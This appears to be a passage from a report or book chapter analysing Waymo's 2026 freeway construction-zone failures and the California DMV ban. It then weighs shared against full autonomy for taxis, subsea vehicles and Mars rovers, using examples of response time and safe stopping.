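Waymo's table leaves out freeways, where its cars had problems in 2026. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones*). Waymo described the first failures and its remedy in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the later count.

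| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs on ramps and into planned roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo then restricted freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars and, from 25 June, began to resume freeway driving |
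| Late July | Freeway rides returned |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more cars entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars did so |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state |

The June update was meant to make the cars better at recognising roadworks and slow them down when they might be in a construction zone. It corrected the priority they gave to avoiding other freeway hazards, which had sometimes led them into the closed lanes. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help.

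When cars kept entering closed lanes, the company changed where they could drive so that they would meet fewer closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the three entries on 9 November came only three days after that change.

The DMV cited two incidents in its statement. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The agency said Waymo's cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrective work after May.

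The ban covers driverless rides and driverless testing. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company also paused freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Its taxis continued to run on ordinary streets.

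On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy on 30 November, so it entered December without a driverless freeway service. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company planned to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo has therefore returned to shared autonomy on freeways while it works on the fault.

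### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

Waymo's crash record is consistent with the ban. The crash comparison excludes freeways. Even if it had included them, the 11 entries into closed lanes in October and November would not have appeared in the injury figures, because none caused a collision or an injury.

An average can also hide a danger that it does include. Suppose a fleet drives 0.1% of its miles through roadworks and crashes there 50 times as often as human drivers, but 80% less often everywhere else. If people crash equally often in both places, the fleet's overall rate relative to theirs is:

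0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 50 ≈ 0.25

The fleet still has 75% fewer crashes than human drivers. Almost everyone on the road is safer, but road repair workers face 50 times the usual danger.

Cars in a fleet are also more likely than human drivers to repeat each other's mistakes. The two recalls list 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or roadworks, and 18 of them happened on four days. If one car misreads the layout of a closure, the next car with the same software is likely to do the same. A human driver might also enter a closed lane, but the driver behind would often notice the error and stay out.

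If the DMV wants 95% confidence that Waymo's cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, it should ask for a record of about 3,000 closures without an entry. These would have to be different closures, because 3,000 trips past one set of cones would reveal little about how the cars handle others.

We also don't know whether the June update helped. Waymo has not said how many closures its cars passed correctly, so 11 entries in 40 days could mean that the cars entered one in 100 of the closures they encountered, or one in 10,000. A low rate would be an achievement, but the DMV had good reason to act without knowing the rate, because the cars had failed again after a fix, and then again after a change meant to keep them away from closures.

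A similar problem has arisen with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then moved off before the bus switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. In November 2026, the federal road-safety regulator began to examine whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

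### The case for keeping people involved

Some researchers see these failures as a reason to keep a person in the loop permanently. David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that full autonomy is the wrong goal. He draws on decades of work with undersea vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft, where automation usually changed what people did instead of replacing them. On all six Apollo landings, for example, the commander took partial control from the automatic system to choose a good landing place, while the computer still stabilised the craft.

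Sethu Vijayakumar, a roboticist at the University of Edinburgh, similarly argues that in hazardous places the robot should handle forces and movements too quick for a distant operator, while the person contributes goals and judgement.

Lex Fridman applied this idea to cars in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2018). A car without a driver has to handle almost every situation correctly. Fridman argues that designers should instead expect the machine to be imperfect, and have it show the driver what it is uncertain about and monitor the driver as closely as the road. The driver and the machine can then make up for each other's weaknesses, as in haptic shared control.

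Fridman and his colleagues also found evidence that supervision can work. In a 2019 study, they followed 21 Teslas whose owners used Autopilot for about 35% of their miles. Drivers took over in a difficult situation about once every 9 miles of Autopilot use and generally seemed to stay attentive enough to do so.

One objection is that a system that needs help every 9 miles keeps its driver alert, whereas drivers would have much less reason to watch one that needed help every 9,000 miles. Research on takeovers suggests that many would stop watching. Mindell's examples also involve trained professionals. An Apollo commander had practised the landing for months and was fully engaged for the few minutes it took, while a commuter supervises the same road every morning.

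### The case for removing the driver

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, began with a system that drivers had to supervise. In 2012, it let employees use the system on motorways and filmed them. Some put on make-up or used their phones, and at least one fell asleep. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the footage was frightening and that the drivers had lost track of what was happening around them. The company stopped the trial and decided to build a car that would never need its passenger to take over.

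Developers who took this route argue that half-attentive supervision is worse than either manual control or persistent autonomy. Designers can leave some failures for the driver to handle, while the driver relaxes because the machine seems capable. Carmakers have not done enough to prevent this. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards on 14 partial-automation systems. It gave 11 its lowest grade and only one an acceptable rating.

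A driverless design makes the company responsible for every failure. The company cannot blame an inattentive customer, so it has a strong reason to find the failures itself. Waymo's record on city streets is the best evidence for this approach.

However, removing even a poor supervisor makes the car safer only if the machine improves enough to make up for the errors that person caught, or if the person was causing many accidents. Waymo's cars had reached a high standard on city streets before the company removed the driver, but on freeways an attentive person could easily have corrected some of their errors near roadworks.

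Waymo also relied on supervising drivers to develop its system, and does so again in its freeway tests. This is easier to defend than selling a similar system to the public, because a company can train its test drivers, limit their shifts and check that they are watching. Companies do not always take these precautions, as Uber's failure in Tempe shows.

### Choosing by circumstances

Both sides can be right about different vehicles. A third view is that designers should not aim for one mode everywhere, and should consider four things about each job:

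- **The task:** Is it routine or unusual, and can the vehicle undo a mistake?
- **The link:** Can a person see a problem and send a command before it causes harm?
- **The consequences:** If the vehicle fails, who could be hurt, and what would be lost?
- **A safe stop:** Can the vehicle reach one from any point on its route, even after a fault?

The link can be checked with simple arithmetic. A person can serve as the fallback for a hazard only if:

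delay there and back + time for the person to respond < time left to act

The table applies this to three hazards. It assumes that a supervisor takes 3 seconds to respond, close to the average in takeover experiments, and that the taxi needs 12 metres to brake.

| Hazard | Delay there and back | Delay plus response | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle on a cable drifts at 10 cm per second towards a panel 1 metre away | 0.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 10 seconds |
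| Person steps out 30 metres in front of a taxi at 50 km/h, with a remote supervisor | 0.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Mars rover at 4 cm per second approaches a rock 10 metres away | 40 minutes | Over 40 minutes | About 4 minutes |

Of the three supervisors, only the underwater pilot has time to respond. A supervisor needs that time, but also has to be watching and understand what to do.

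The main objection to choosing a mode by circumstances is that circumstances change during a journey. A vehicle that switches modes each time will need frequent handovers, a weak point of shared autonomy. The company must also assure the safety of each mode separately. And designers under commercial pressure may apply the criteria loosely, for instance by counting a stop in a live traffic lane as a safe one.

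Designers can avoid much of the first problem by planning mode changes for when the vehicle is stationary, such as at a depot or dock. The last problem needs an outside check. A regulator can ask a company to demonstrate its safe stop in every part of the operational design domain, and refuse permission for the parts where it cannot.

### A subsea repair

Suppose an oil company has to replace a damaged valve on the seabed. The job is unusual, a mistake could release oil, and some steps cannot be undone. But the vehicle has a cable to a ship and can hover safely while the pilot thinks.

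Shared autonomy suits this job best. The machine should hold the vehicle still against the current and line up the arm, since it can correct small movements faster than a pilot. The pilot should choose the valve, approve each irreversible step and inspect the result on video. In the PANDORA tank trial, the vehicle twice reported success even though the handles were at the wrong angle. A pilot who looked at the handles would have had a good chance of noticing.

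A vehicle doing routine inspection of the same site can do less damage if it only takes pictures, stays clear of the equipment and returns to a dock on the seabed, so the company could reasonably leave it to work alone for weeks. The company would then pay for a ship and a pilot only when the pictures showed something to repair. Under an ice shelf, where there may be no cable and no ship nearby, the company would have to give the vehicle more independence or leave the repair undone.

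### A city taxi

Some hazards leave a taxi only a second or two to react, so a remote supervisor cannot be the fallback for them. A driver in the car could be, but would have to pay attention for hours while doing very little. If the system has already been shown to drive well on the streets it will serve, the better choice is to remove the driver and keep remote assistance for problems that can wait.

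This choice depends on the car being able to stop safely when it gets no answer, and the San Francisco blackout showed that this is not guaranteed. In a city, speeds are low and there is often a kerb to pull up to, but on a freeway a stopped car is a serious hazard and the shoulder may be closed for roadworks. A company should therefore decide on freeways separately, using freeway evidence that includes how its cars behave at closures missing from their maps. Until it has that evidence, its taxis can take slower routes, as Waymo's did after the ban.

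Safety in other conditions also needs to be assessed separately. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because, on faster roads, they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. A long safety record on dry streets could not have shown how the cars would handle floods.

A carmaker whose system is not good enough to drive alone could sell it for drivers to supervise, but insurers have found little evidence that this prevents crashes. Leaving the driver in manual control, with automatic emergency braking as a backup, is less impressive but better supported by evidence.

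### A rover beyond timely contact

A Mars rover has to drive, check its progress and protect itself without waiting for help from Earth. With a signal delay of 20 minutes each way, it could travel nearly 100 metres between photographing an obstacle and receiving a command to stop.

A planetary rover can still leave many decisions to people because it can usually stop safely. On firm ground, it can wait for hours or days while engineers study its pictures, and nobody nearby is at risk. It should act alone when it can undo the action, but wait for instructions from Earth before doing something it may not be able to undo, such as drilling into its only sample or entering soft soil. Huang and colleagues used the same distinction for their simulated Moon rover.

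Persistent autonomy is worth its extra cost and difficulty when no person can answer in time and the vehicle cannot safely wait. For example, if dust is covering a rover's solar panels and its battery will run out before the next contact, stopping will not save it. Its designers have to enable it to find a sunnier slope, shut down its instruments or take some other risk by itself.
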